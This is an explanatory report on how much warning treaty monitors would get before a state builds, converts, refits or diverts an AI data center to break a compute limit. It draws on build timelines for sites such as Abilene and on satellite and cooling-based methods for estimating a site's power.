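# How much warning do new and repurposed AI data centers give?

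## What is a detection window, and which routes to a forbidden cluster does it measure?

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Most would do this by controlling computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and outsiders can count chips and buildings more easily than they can inspect software. For example, Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a ceiling on the computation used to train any one model, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty along those lines. To cheat on such an agreement, a state that has signed it needs a cluster outside the other parties' control (a cluster is a large set of AI chips wired together to work on one job).

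Acquiring a forbidden cluster takes time, and some of the work is visible from outside. The detection window is the time between a project's first outward sign and the day it can do the forbidden work. To respond before the cluster runs, the other parties have to find the project, understand it and react within that window. Proposals already take building speed into account for this reason. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, partly because the fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build. The window is shorter the more of the cluster a state already has.

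### What a cluster consists of

AI chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry's hardware. Racks in older data centers draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, according to *Building 100kW+ GPU Racks* by the hardware vendor Introl. Nearly all the electricity a rack uses turns into heat, so an AI cluster needs industrial-scale cooling equipment.

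The chips also generally have to sit close together because they constantly exchange data, as the chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis point out. The network that connects them is itself large. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes a reference design in which 8,192 chips need 256 switches near the racks and another 36 to connect those switches. Copper cable between racks works up to about 3 metres, and the optical cable for the lower layer of switches reaches roughly 50 metres.

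Cluster size is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts other chips by dividing their total peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s in such servers draw about 130 megawatts (MW). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, equates 100 MW with the demand of roughly 75,000 homes.

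Published figures for the same cluster differ because they count different things. Teague and colleagues estimate that the chips alone take about 70 MW. IT power is the power available to everything that computes, stores or moves data. Adding the 14 percent that Epoch AI allows on top of the servers brings it to about 145 MW, close to the 150 MW that both Teague and colleagues and SemiAnalysis give. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead. To estimate it, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, which puts the whole site at roughly 175 to 200 MW.

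The power needed to reach a limit set in H100-equivalents falls as hardware improves, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's database lists the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 1,018,696 H100-equivalents and 824 MW of IT power. At that ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents need only about 81 MW. Anyone who looks for clusters by their power use therefore has to look for smaller sites over time.

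### Four routes

New construction means building a data center on cleared land, with its own power and cooling. Crews clear and level the ground, pour foundations and put up walls and a roof. They install a substation, or equipment to generate electricity on the site without passing it through the public grid's meter (behind-the-meter power). Then they add cooling units, backup generators, racks and chips. Analysts at Epoch AI distinguish a finished AI data center from a warehouse by its combination of outdoor or rooftop cooling equipment, a row of generators and a substation. Sealed capsules on the seabed would also count as new construction, with pressure vessels and cable-laying ships in place of concrete. Teague and colleagues consider them a less likely way to cheat than underground sites or sites disguised as ordinary industry.

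Conversion turns an existing factory or warehouse into an AI data center. The best-known case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which occupies a former appliance factory. Because the building already exists, an observer can't watch for cleared land, new foundations or a rising frame. But the building still lacks enough electricity and cooling for an AI data center, and most of the equipment to supply them has to stand outdoors.

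A refit puts AI chips into a site that already has large power and cooling, such as a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated 10,275 MW between them, the largest with up to 500 MW. A mine of that size would have enough power for two clusters of 100,000 H100s each. The remaining work is mostly indoors, where workers remove the old machines, install racks and network cable, and rebuild the power distribution and cooling for equipment that is many times denser. Depending on the site, the owner may also have to add cooling outside.

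Diversion is the use of a running AI cluster for work that the agreement forbids. It requires no further physical work, because the operator only has to change which jobs run on the cluster. The economist Li Gan explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that an AI company serves its customers, trains stronger models and does safety research on the same chips, so computing power that goes to one use is unavailable for the others. Some clusters will suit a given job better than others, but the building and the power connection can stay as they were.

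Each route is less visible from outside than the one before it because it starts later in the same sequence of building work. But an inspector with access to a site's records might well notice a diversion sooner than a satellite analyst notices a refit.

### Two verification tasks

A declared facility is one that its owner has reported to the other parties of an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its account of verification around such reports. Verifiers must check that the reports are true, that the reported activity is allowed, and that nothing is missing from the reports. The paper divides this last check into two tasks. One is to establish that no undeclared large cluster exists. The other is to account for the use of known clusters, so that no large job runs on them unreported.

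New construction, conversion and refit all belong to the search for undeclared clusters. The search has to cover known data centers as well as unknown ones, because a cluster is the equipment inside a data center, and that can change. An owner might have reported a building full of web servers years ago and since filled half of it with AI racks. Baker and colleagues therefore list clusters inside known data centers separately from standalone ones. Diversion belongs to the accounting task or, if the operator reports the job but lies about what it is, to the check on whether reports are true. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction between unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs.

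Evidence for one task, detection or accounting, is of little use for the other. A photograph can show that a data center exists and roughly how much power it can use, but not which program is running. A site can also move from one task to the other. If a state declares a new campus during construction, as it should, the campus moves from detection to accounting on the day it opens.

Baker and colleagues also argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a state that wants to hide a violation will choose the task at which it is least likely to be caught. Likewise, long notice of new construction helps little if the same state can divert a declared cluster overnight. They acknowledge that this argument is limited because costs differ between the tasks. A state whose declared clusters are full of inspectors and measuring devices may prefer to build a new one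 slowly in secret.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to watching sites, because few companies make chips, secret data centers may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training will let many separate sites act as one. Complete tracking would close off the three routes that need new chips, but tracking is far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster. A million chips would fill ten clusters of 100,000. Tracking also doesn't help with diversion, because the chips are where their owner said they were.

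### From detection window to warning time

Wasil and colleagues call a warning early if it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. The detection window alone does not settle whether that happens, because a sign that nobody has seen or understood warns nobody. Warning time is what remains of the window after the monitor has done its work:

**warning time = date the cluster is ready − (date of first outward sign + observation delay + recognition lag + assessment time)**

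The first outward sign is the earliest trace that someone outside the project could in principle detect. It may be land cleared of trees, or a permit application that the owner files before digging starts.

Observation delay is the time that trace takes to reach the monitor in an image or a record. A satellite has to pass overhead in clear weather, and a permit office may publish an application late or not at all.

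Recognition lag is the time between a site becoming visible in the monitor's material and an analyst identifying it as an AI data center. It can be long even when the images are good, because someone has to look in the right place and know what to look for. While searching for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, analysts at Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. They identified another group of Amazon buildings, in Madison County, Mississippi, only after a newspaper reported that the company was building there, and they confirmed the identification by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

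Assessment time is the time between identifying a site as an AI data center and establishing that it breaks the agreement. The monitor has to work out how large the site is, who controls it and what it is for, and governments have to believe the answer. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an impossible figure for its size, because its analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. Ownership and use are even harder to determine. Epoch AI's database names a user for 71 of its 96 sites and marks some of those names as speculative, even though the sites are mostly commercial projects whose owners have no treaty to evade.

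The formula leaves out the time needed to respond. Gan notes that a US government assessment of START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear arms, already distinguished three things: collecting information, judging how much a given violation would matter, and having countermeasures in time. Sanctions, negotiations or a restarted research programme all take time, which has to come out of whatever warning is left.

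Warning time is negative when the three delays add up to more than the detection window, because the monitor then reaches its conclusion after the cluster is ready. With diversion, this is the case almost by definition. The cluster was ready before anyone decided to misuse it, so any outward sign comes after the forbidden work is possible.

Detection can still be useful when the window is negative. Gan uses a later deadline, the day on which a cheating country catches up with a rival that has paused. The rival is safe as long as detection and response together take less time than catching up. In Gan's illustrative model, a country that starts cheating a year into a pause catches up in 8.6 months, so a monitor that needs ten months would miss even this later deadline, while one that needs five would leave time to respond. However, the other parties would then be dealing with a cluster that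 is already running, and the violator would benefit from every week of delay.

### When the cluster counts as ready

Large data centers open in stages. Epoch AI's entry for Abilene in March 2026 lists two buildings in operation, two more that looked complete but were not fully running, a fifth under light construction and a sixth without its chillers. The two working buildings held about 255,000 H100-equivalents, so one of them alone would have exceeded a limit of 100,000. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska that already runs an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 904,000 in the third quarter of 2028. A monitor that measured warning time up to the completion of either campus would overestimate it by months or years.

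The end date is therefore the day enough capacity is running to break the rule. This may be the day of first operation, when part of a site starts running computers, or a later day if the first part is too small. That depends on the agreement's size limit, and proposed limits vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit clusters above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 5,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents if the limit refers to 8-bit arithmetic. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would place anything above 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, which satellites can't detect.

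Other limits apply to the total computation in a training run, so the cluster is ready some time before the violation is complete. Running at 40 percent of their peak rate, 100,000 H100s would pass a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours and a limit of 10²⁷ in about five months. Under the looser limit, the other parties might still interrupt the run, but it is safer not to count those months as warning, since by then the violator has a working cluster and observing the building site reveals nothing more.

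The limits will probably have to come down. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen threefold each year. If a limit falls at that pace, a first building that is too small to break the rule one year could be large enough the next, even if the building doesn't change.

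## How long does a new AI data center take to build?

The fastest-built large AI data centers on newly cleared land started running computers about 16 months after clearing began. Others took two and a half years or more, and completing a whole campus takes longer still. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, whose database in late November 2026 covered 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The database leaves out planned sites until construction has started and completion looks likely, so it is a poor guide to projects that fail.

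Build times depend on where the count starts and ends. Epoch AI counts from the first clearing or building work that appears in satellite images or local permits until the data center first operates. Its analysts infer the date of first operation from official documents or from images of a finished building with power and cooling in place. By default, they assume a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If power or cooling equipment is still missing by then, they push the date back until it appears.

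The measured build time can halve depending on when the count starts. At Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, clearing began in February 2024 and the first seven buildings were running 16 months later, in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) counts from September 2024 and reports seven buildings running within seven months. A monitor should use the earlier date, because land clearing on that scale is already a visible sign of the project.

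### From land purchase to first operation

A developer first buys land and arranges electricity. This can take months or years, and little may change on the ground in the meantime. In Fayetteville, Georgia, the developer QTS bought 615 acres for a campus unveiled in August 2022 under the code name Project Excalibur, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, which covers the same campus, dates the first clearing to April 2023, eight months after the unveiling. In Abilene, Texas, the substation that supplies the first two buildings dates from 2022, two years before crews cleared the land for them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

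Once crews are on site, the shell goes up fairly quickly. Several campuses of Stargate, a building programme involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, are now at this stage. Foundation work was visible six weeks after clearing began in Port Washington, Wisconsin, after about three months in Saline Township, Michigan, and after four months in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, according to Globaia (2026), a website that republishes Epoch AI's site histories. In Shackelford County, Texas, steel framing had just started after five and a half months, and crews were roofing the first building after eight and a half, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. These timings come from images taken weeks or months apart, so the crews may have reached each stage somewhat earlier.

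A data center can be less than halfway to operating when its shell is finished. Contractors still have to install cooling units, generators and a substation, wire and pipe the interior, bring in the racks and test everything. Epoch AI's rule allows 150 days for this work, which looks too short. In the two buildings with the firmest evidence, it took about nine months. One is the first building at Abilene, whose shell was complete in December 2024 according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects. The other is a Google building in Arcola, Virginia, where analysts could see the cooling towers running. At four more Google and Amazon buildings in Globaia's copy, the work took six to eight months, although the analysts partly inferred those dates from the time that had passed. If the 150-day rule is too short, a monitor using it will expect clusters to be ready too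 early, which is safer than expecting them too late.

Installing the racks takes perhaps three months of the build. Oracle began delivering them to Abilene's first building in June 2025, before the interior work was due to finish in September. Epoch AI thinks three months were enough to bring the building up to 50,000 chips.

Much of the work on a campus overlaps. On 26 September 2025, Abilene's Building 1 was running and Building 2 was still full of trucks and construction equipment. Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had a finished roof.

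Power often determines how long a data center takes to build, because nothing else can substitute for it. According to the histories that Globaia republishes, a Microsoft building in San Antonio was finished before its substation. For Saline Township, Epoch AI bases its completion date on when the local utility will supply the full load, rather than on the pace of construction.

### Abilene, building by building

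OpenAI's campus in Abilene has eight similar buildings, which the developer Crusoe built and Oracle filled with chips. All dates in the table come from Epoch AI, except the date for the first shell, which comes from Cleanview.

| Date | Months since clearing began | Progress | H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | 0 | Clearing begins for Buildings 1 and 2 | 0 |
| December 2024 | about 7 | First shell complete | 0 |
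| June 2025 | about 13 | First racks arrive | not known |
| 26 September 2025 | 16 | Building 1 running, Building 4 roofed | 127,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | 19 | Building 2 running | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | 24 | Buildings 3 and 4 running | 509,000 |
| 28 July 2026 | 26 | Buildings 5 to 8 all roofed | 509,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | 27 | Buildings 5 and 6 running | 764,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | 29 | Buildings 7 and 8 running (estimate) | 1,019,000 |

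Some of these dates are better supported than others. Crusoe announced that the first phase was live on 30 September 2025, and an Oracle executive told investors on 10 September 2026 that six buildings had been handed over. The date for the last two buildings is extrapolated from how long Building 3 took to start operating after reaching a similar state. Earlier estimates have been too optimistic. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four running buildings. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which is enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI has since corrected its record.

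The campus could have done a great deal of forbidden work before it was finished. If every running chip had been used for a single training job, at the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier, the job would have passed 10²⁷ operations in early January 2026, ten months before the last buildings opened. It would have reached about 10²⁸ by 1 November. Under a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the detection window therefore closed 16 months after clearing began, 13 months before construction ended.

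Lower limits would have shortened the window. If technicians filled Building 1 at an even rate over three months, it passed 5,000 H100-equivalents within days and 50,000 after about five weeks. Under either limit, the window was 13 or 14 months.

Later buildings on a campus can take as long to build as the first. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, similar to Building 1. The campus grew quickly because crews worked on several buildings at once.

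### How long does it take to reach 1 GW?

Epoch AI also measures the time from the start of construction until a site reaches 1 GW of facility power. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) put it at 1 to 3.6 years. That range relied on forecasts because, according to Epoch AI's current records, none of the sites had reached 1 GW when it was published in November 2025. Five were expected to do so between January and July 2026.

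All five missed their forecast dates for reaching 1 GW. New Carlisle reached it in March instead of January, and Abilene around November instead of July. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, forecast for February, had passed 1 GW by mid-June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. All four buildings at Microsoft's Fayetteville campus are now running, but the campus has 636 MW of IT power, which is well short of 1 GW even after adding cooling and other overhead. Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, is also short, at 676 MW of IT power.

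An updated range can therefore draw on only three sites. Measured from the first clearing of land, Colossus 2 took 1.3 years, New Carlisle 2.1 and Abilene 2.4. Colossus 2 had a head start because xAI began next to an existing building, so only New Carlisle and Abilene were built from bare ground.

These crossing dates are approximate. Multiplying New Carlisle's IT power by Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.2 gives a facility power of about 1.09 GW in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about one in five estimates of IT power is off by more than a factor of 1.4. An error of that size could move the crossing date by months.

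The range of 1.3 to 2.4 years also excludes every site that has not yet reached 1 GW. Clearing for Prometheus began in April 2022, so if the campus reaches 1 GW, it will have taken more than four and a half years. Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, had 369 MW of IT power nearly three years after clearing began in July 2023. Epoch AI uses a working median of 2 to 2.5 years in the histories that Globaia republishes. For a Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, its analysts allowed more than three years because they considered delays more likely than speed-ups.

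The time it takes a data center to reach 1 GW is useful for forecasting the industry's growth, but it overstates how much warning the parties to an agreement would get, because a cluster can exceed a size limit at a fraction of that power.

### Modules, tents and gas turbines

Construction has become faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) looked at 138 US projects scheduled to open in 2025 and found that the median build was five months shorter than in older planning models. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring and build forecasts, credits standard modular designs, temporary structures and tighter control of supply chains, but doesn't separate their effects. It also found that large campuses often went up as fast as small sites, or faster, so a monitor can't count on a bigger project to give longer notice.

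The most unusual of these methods is Meta's use of tents. For part of Prometheus, the company dropped the data center design it had refined over a decade and decided to put tens of thousands of chips in weatherproof fabric halls, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. Workers can install prefabricated power and cooling modules in these halls without waiting for concrete walls to cure. SynMax reports that one Meta tent project had its first structures on 22 June 2025, eight weeks after clearing on 27 April. SynMax does not name the site, but the dates fit the southern row of tents at New Albany. City permits put the start of construction there between April and August 2025, according to Baxtel's *Meta*.

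SynMax calls this the fastest project in its data. However, there is good evidence that the New Albany tents started running much later than their quick assembly suggests. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* notes that they looked structurally complete in May 2026, while construction continued around them and at the gas plant next door. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six southern tents. About 69 percent of the gas plant's turbine capacity was running, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating. If clearing began in late April 2025, the first tents took at most about 16 months to start running, and may not have been faster than Abilene's conventional buildings.

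The northern tents show even more clearly that the shell was not the bottleneck. Five of them, in a section that had just been started on 12 March 2026, had roofs by 18 May. By the end of August all twelve looked finished, but none was running because their power plants weren't ready. Epoch AI expects six of them to stand idle until the third quarter of 2028.

Tents would save more time for a builder who already had power. The tent halls took weeks or a few months to assemble, so a state with a spare power plant and a stock of chips and cooling equipment could plausibly cut the window well below 16 months. No known project has combined tents, spare power and stockpiled equipment on an empty site. The closest case is Colossus 2, where xAI used an existing building and gas turbines and had its first cluster running in under eight months.

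Generating electricity on site can save time. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will use gas plants to avoid long queues for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI. At Abilene, Crusoe ordered its first ten turbines in December 2024 and had finished 360 MW of generating capacity by January 2026, Cleanview reports. The campus's new 1 GW substation was still unfinished that month and didn't look complete until July, so on-site power arrived perhaps half a year sooner. It doesn't explain the quick start of Abilene's first two buildings, though, because the older 200 MW substation had enough capacity for both.

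### What still delays projects

Many announced data centers never get far enough for these build times to apply. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, that were supposed to open in 2026. By April 2026 it thought about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, were likely to open that year. Some companies also stop partway. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025, and OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene, although Microsoft then took on the neighboring site. Epoch AI lists financing, equipment supply and political opposition as risks for the rest of Stargate. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the seven Stargate sites, has already banned future data centers.

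A government building a forbidden cluster might avoid several of these problems. It could fund the project without lenders, overrule local objections and give the project priority on the grid. It would still need transformers, turbines, chillers and skilled crews, and would have to get them without drawing attention. Fast commercial projects are therefore a better guide than slow ones to how much warning to expect, since their owners were already spending heavily to save time.

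### Is construction faster outside the United States?

Records for countries other than the US are sparse and often cover only a single site. The table compares the time from first land clearing to first operation at five US campuses and five elsewhere. The dates come from Globaia's September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's histories.

| Site | Country | Clearing began | First operation | Months | IT power at first operation |
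|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | United States | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 103 MW |
| Amazon New Carlisle | United States | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 398 MW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | United States | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | 321 MW |
| Microsoft Mount Pleasant | United States | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | 369 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | United States | April 2022 | October 2025 | 42 | 76 MW |
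| Huawei Horinger | China | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 | 48 MW |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | June 2025 | December 2026 (forecast) | 18 | 200 MW |
| Google Waltham Cross | United Kingdom | January 2024 | September 2025 | 20 | 88 MW |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | January 2024 | July 2025 | 18 | 42 MW |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | July 2022 | May 2025 | 34 | 33 MW |

Build times range from 16 to 42 months in the US alone, so the builder and the state of the power supply seem to matter more than the country. The British and Norwegian sites took 20 and 18 months, close to the fastest American ones, but are much smaller than most of the American campuses.

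The Gulf figure is a forecast that Epoch AI based on images from November 2025. Its analysts compared the Abu Dhabi buildings with a similar data center in Ajman, also in the United Arab Emirates, that was more than a year late. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman site but were going up faster, so the analysts expected both to be ready in December 2026.

The start date for Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is well established because an official ceremony marked the beginning of work. The end date is less certain because Epoch AI assumed that Huawei needed three months to fit out a finished building there, rather than Epoch's usual assumption of five. With five, the site would have taken about 22 months. One campus is too little evidence to tell whether China builds faster in general.

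Horinger also gained computing capacity more slowly than the building dates suggest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a November 2026 revision that put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW. Huawei's chips there deliver well under half as much computing per megawatt as the Nvidia chips at Abilene, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 210 MW at Horinger, compared with about 80 MW at Abilene. After three years of construction, Horinger was still below 100,000 H100-equivalents.

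## What do satellites see, how soon, and what do they miss?

Satellite images can show construction progress at a known data center almost week by week. They are much worse for finding a data center that nobody has reported, and they can't show what a finished one is computing. A monitor has to treat these as separate tasks, because an image good enough for one may be of little use for another.

Construction takes 16 months or more. A monitor who knows about a site from the first clearing gets nearly all of that time as warning, while one who recognises it only when its cooling equipment is installed gets about half.

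### What different satellites show

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same place every few days, and anyone can download the images for free. Their resolution is 10 metres, meaning each pixel covers a 10-metre square of ground. A building of 100,000 square metres covers about 1,000 pixels, so cleared land and large new buildings show up clearly. A large cooling fan, about 5.5 metres across, is smaller than one pixel. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used vegetation changes in Sentinel-2 images to detect the start of construction at 19 sites.

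Recognising a data center takes much sharper images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) gives 50 centimetres as the minimum resolution for features such as substations and cooling towers. The small fans on some cooling units become distinct only below about 30 centimetres. Commercial satellites reach this resolution, and companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell the images for $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

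Monitoring a known site with commercial satellite images costs far less than searching a country for unknown ones. The working notes *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT* list a price of $200 for one sharp image of the Stargate campus in Abilene in May 2025. At that price, a monthly image of each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $230,000 a year. Covering all of China once in sharp images, at $15 per square kilometre, would cost more than $140 million. Governments with their own satellites don't pay these prices, but even they can't photograph a whole country in fine detail every week.

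Images also arrive with a delay. The Abilene image took 90 minutes to deliver, but the satellite had taken it several weeks earlier, and nothing newer was for sale. Google Earth's free images were at least a year old. A customer can order a new image, but clouds may block the view for some time. For a site that a monitor is already watching, the observation delay should therefore be between a few days and a few weeks.

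Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they send out their own microwave pulses. Teague and colleagues note that analysts already use radar to identify types of ship, including ships that have switched off their tracking signals. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the methods that researchers still have to assess for monitoring data centers.

Thermal sensors record heat, which can help show whether a finished building has started running. Thermal images from Landsat-8, a US government satellite, have a resolution of 100 metres. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, reaches 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises that the company can detect a data center going live days or weeks before any public announcement, regardless of the weather. SatVu published this sales claim two months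 before HotSat-2 reached orbit. Its example image, of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, came from HotSat-1, whose camera has since failed, according to the space-industry news site Payload. Cloud also obstructs thermal imaging.

Thermal images have nonetheless been useful at sites that analysts already knew. SynMax found in 2026 that a 50 MW building at the Vineland data center was not operating, despite a reported start in October 2025. In a story on the Pulitzer Center's website, journalists used 25 years of satellite images to show an unusually warm area around a data center in Pando, Uruguay. Searching for unknown sites is harder because each SatVu scene covers only 16 square kilometres, and covering China once would take about 600,000 scenes.

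### Following a known site: Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists tested how well satellites can follow construction by reconstructing the history of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. If all 100 MW is IT power, chips as efficient as those at Abilene would give the site about 120,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares free satellite images with Khazna's public statements.

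| Date | Visible in the images | Announced by Khazna |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two fenced construction yards with vehicles and storage units | Nothing |
| 14–15 October 2024 | Outline of the site, with a dark line across disturbed ground | Work has begun; operation by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 16 November 2024 | The dark line is the start of a paved road | |
| April 2025 | Foundations still incomplete on 3 April | Steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 |
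| May and June 2025 | Pale material, probably concrete, covering the foundation layer | |
| 22 August 2025 | Steel frame nearly complete, eastern end still bare | |
| 13 November 2025 | Roof well advanced | |

Khazna announced the steel frame at least four months too early, unless it meant something different by "steel structures", a possibility acknowledged in the study. The original opening date was also unrealistic, and Khazna moved it back by more than a year. A monitor who believed the first announcement would have expected a working cluster far too soon. That mistake is fairly harmless, but a state building a forbidden cluster would have reason to claim it was further from completion than it was, and satellite images would expose that too.

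The earliest signs at Ajman were two fenced yards, which could have belonged to almost any project, and a housing development was under way nearby. Khazna's later announcement of where it was building made it possible to identify the yards as the beginnings of a data center. The announcement came more than five months after the May image. A secret project would have no such announcement, so the recognition lag would continue until something else identified the site.

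The free images were also unevenly spaced in time. The study has none between 16 November 2024 and 3 April 2025, and most of the groundwork could have happened unseen in those four and a half months. A monitor could have filled the gap by buying commercial images or by using free ones at lower resolution.

The study concludes that ordinary optical images are better for tracking construction than for finding data centers or following their operation. Construction changes a large area of ground, so even infrequent or old images are useful. Once the building is finished, little changes outside except the vehicles in the car park.

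Satellite images taken before the roof goes on can also reveal the layout of the foundations, which may show how many rows of racks the building will hold. The roof then hides this layout, so a monitor who discovers the site later can see it only if a satellite happened to photograph the foundations before then.

### From cooling equipment to computing power

After finding a site, analysts need to know how large a cluster it could hold. Companies publish little about power use, so Epoch AI often starts its estimate from the cooling equipment, which has to remove almost all the heat the computers produce. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, describes cooling as a useful clue to power use.

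Analysts first identify the type of cooling equipment, then count the units and their fans and measure their size. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Two formulas convert the result into power:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**facility power = IT power × peak overhead factor**

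The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a peak overhead factor of 1.2 or 1.4 to get the power of the whole site.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these figures. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion, 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons per minute, gives a capacity of about 212 MW.

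Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice. When it had another estimate for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same comparison data, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar equipment. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

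Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI got its impossible figure of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin by applying the formula for evaporative cooling towers to air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat per fan. That is three to four times what Epoch AI's later estimates for the site imply. A smaller error of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

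The model can't estimate power for buildings without visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI has to estimate the power of these buildings from other evidence. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power, but for now a search based on outdoor cooling equipment would miss some large AI data centers.

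Because of these uncertainties, Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence where it can. Its six estimates for Abilene, based on data including chips, cooling equipment and reported power capacity, range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Does the chip problem make satellite estimates useless?

Even an exact power figure is not enough to determine how much computing a site can do, because the Huawei chips at Horinger need more than twice as much power as the chips at Abilene for the same computing. The same row of cooling units could therefore cool a cluster well above or well below a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

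Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a broader version of this objection in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The federation concedes that satellites can't see chips, but argues that images are still valuable for checking construction independently and for making broad estimates of capacity.

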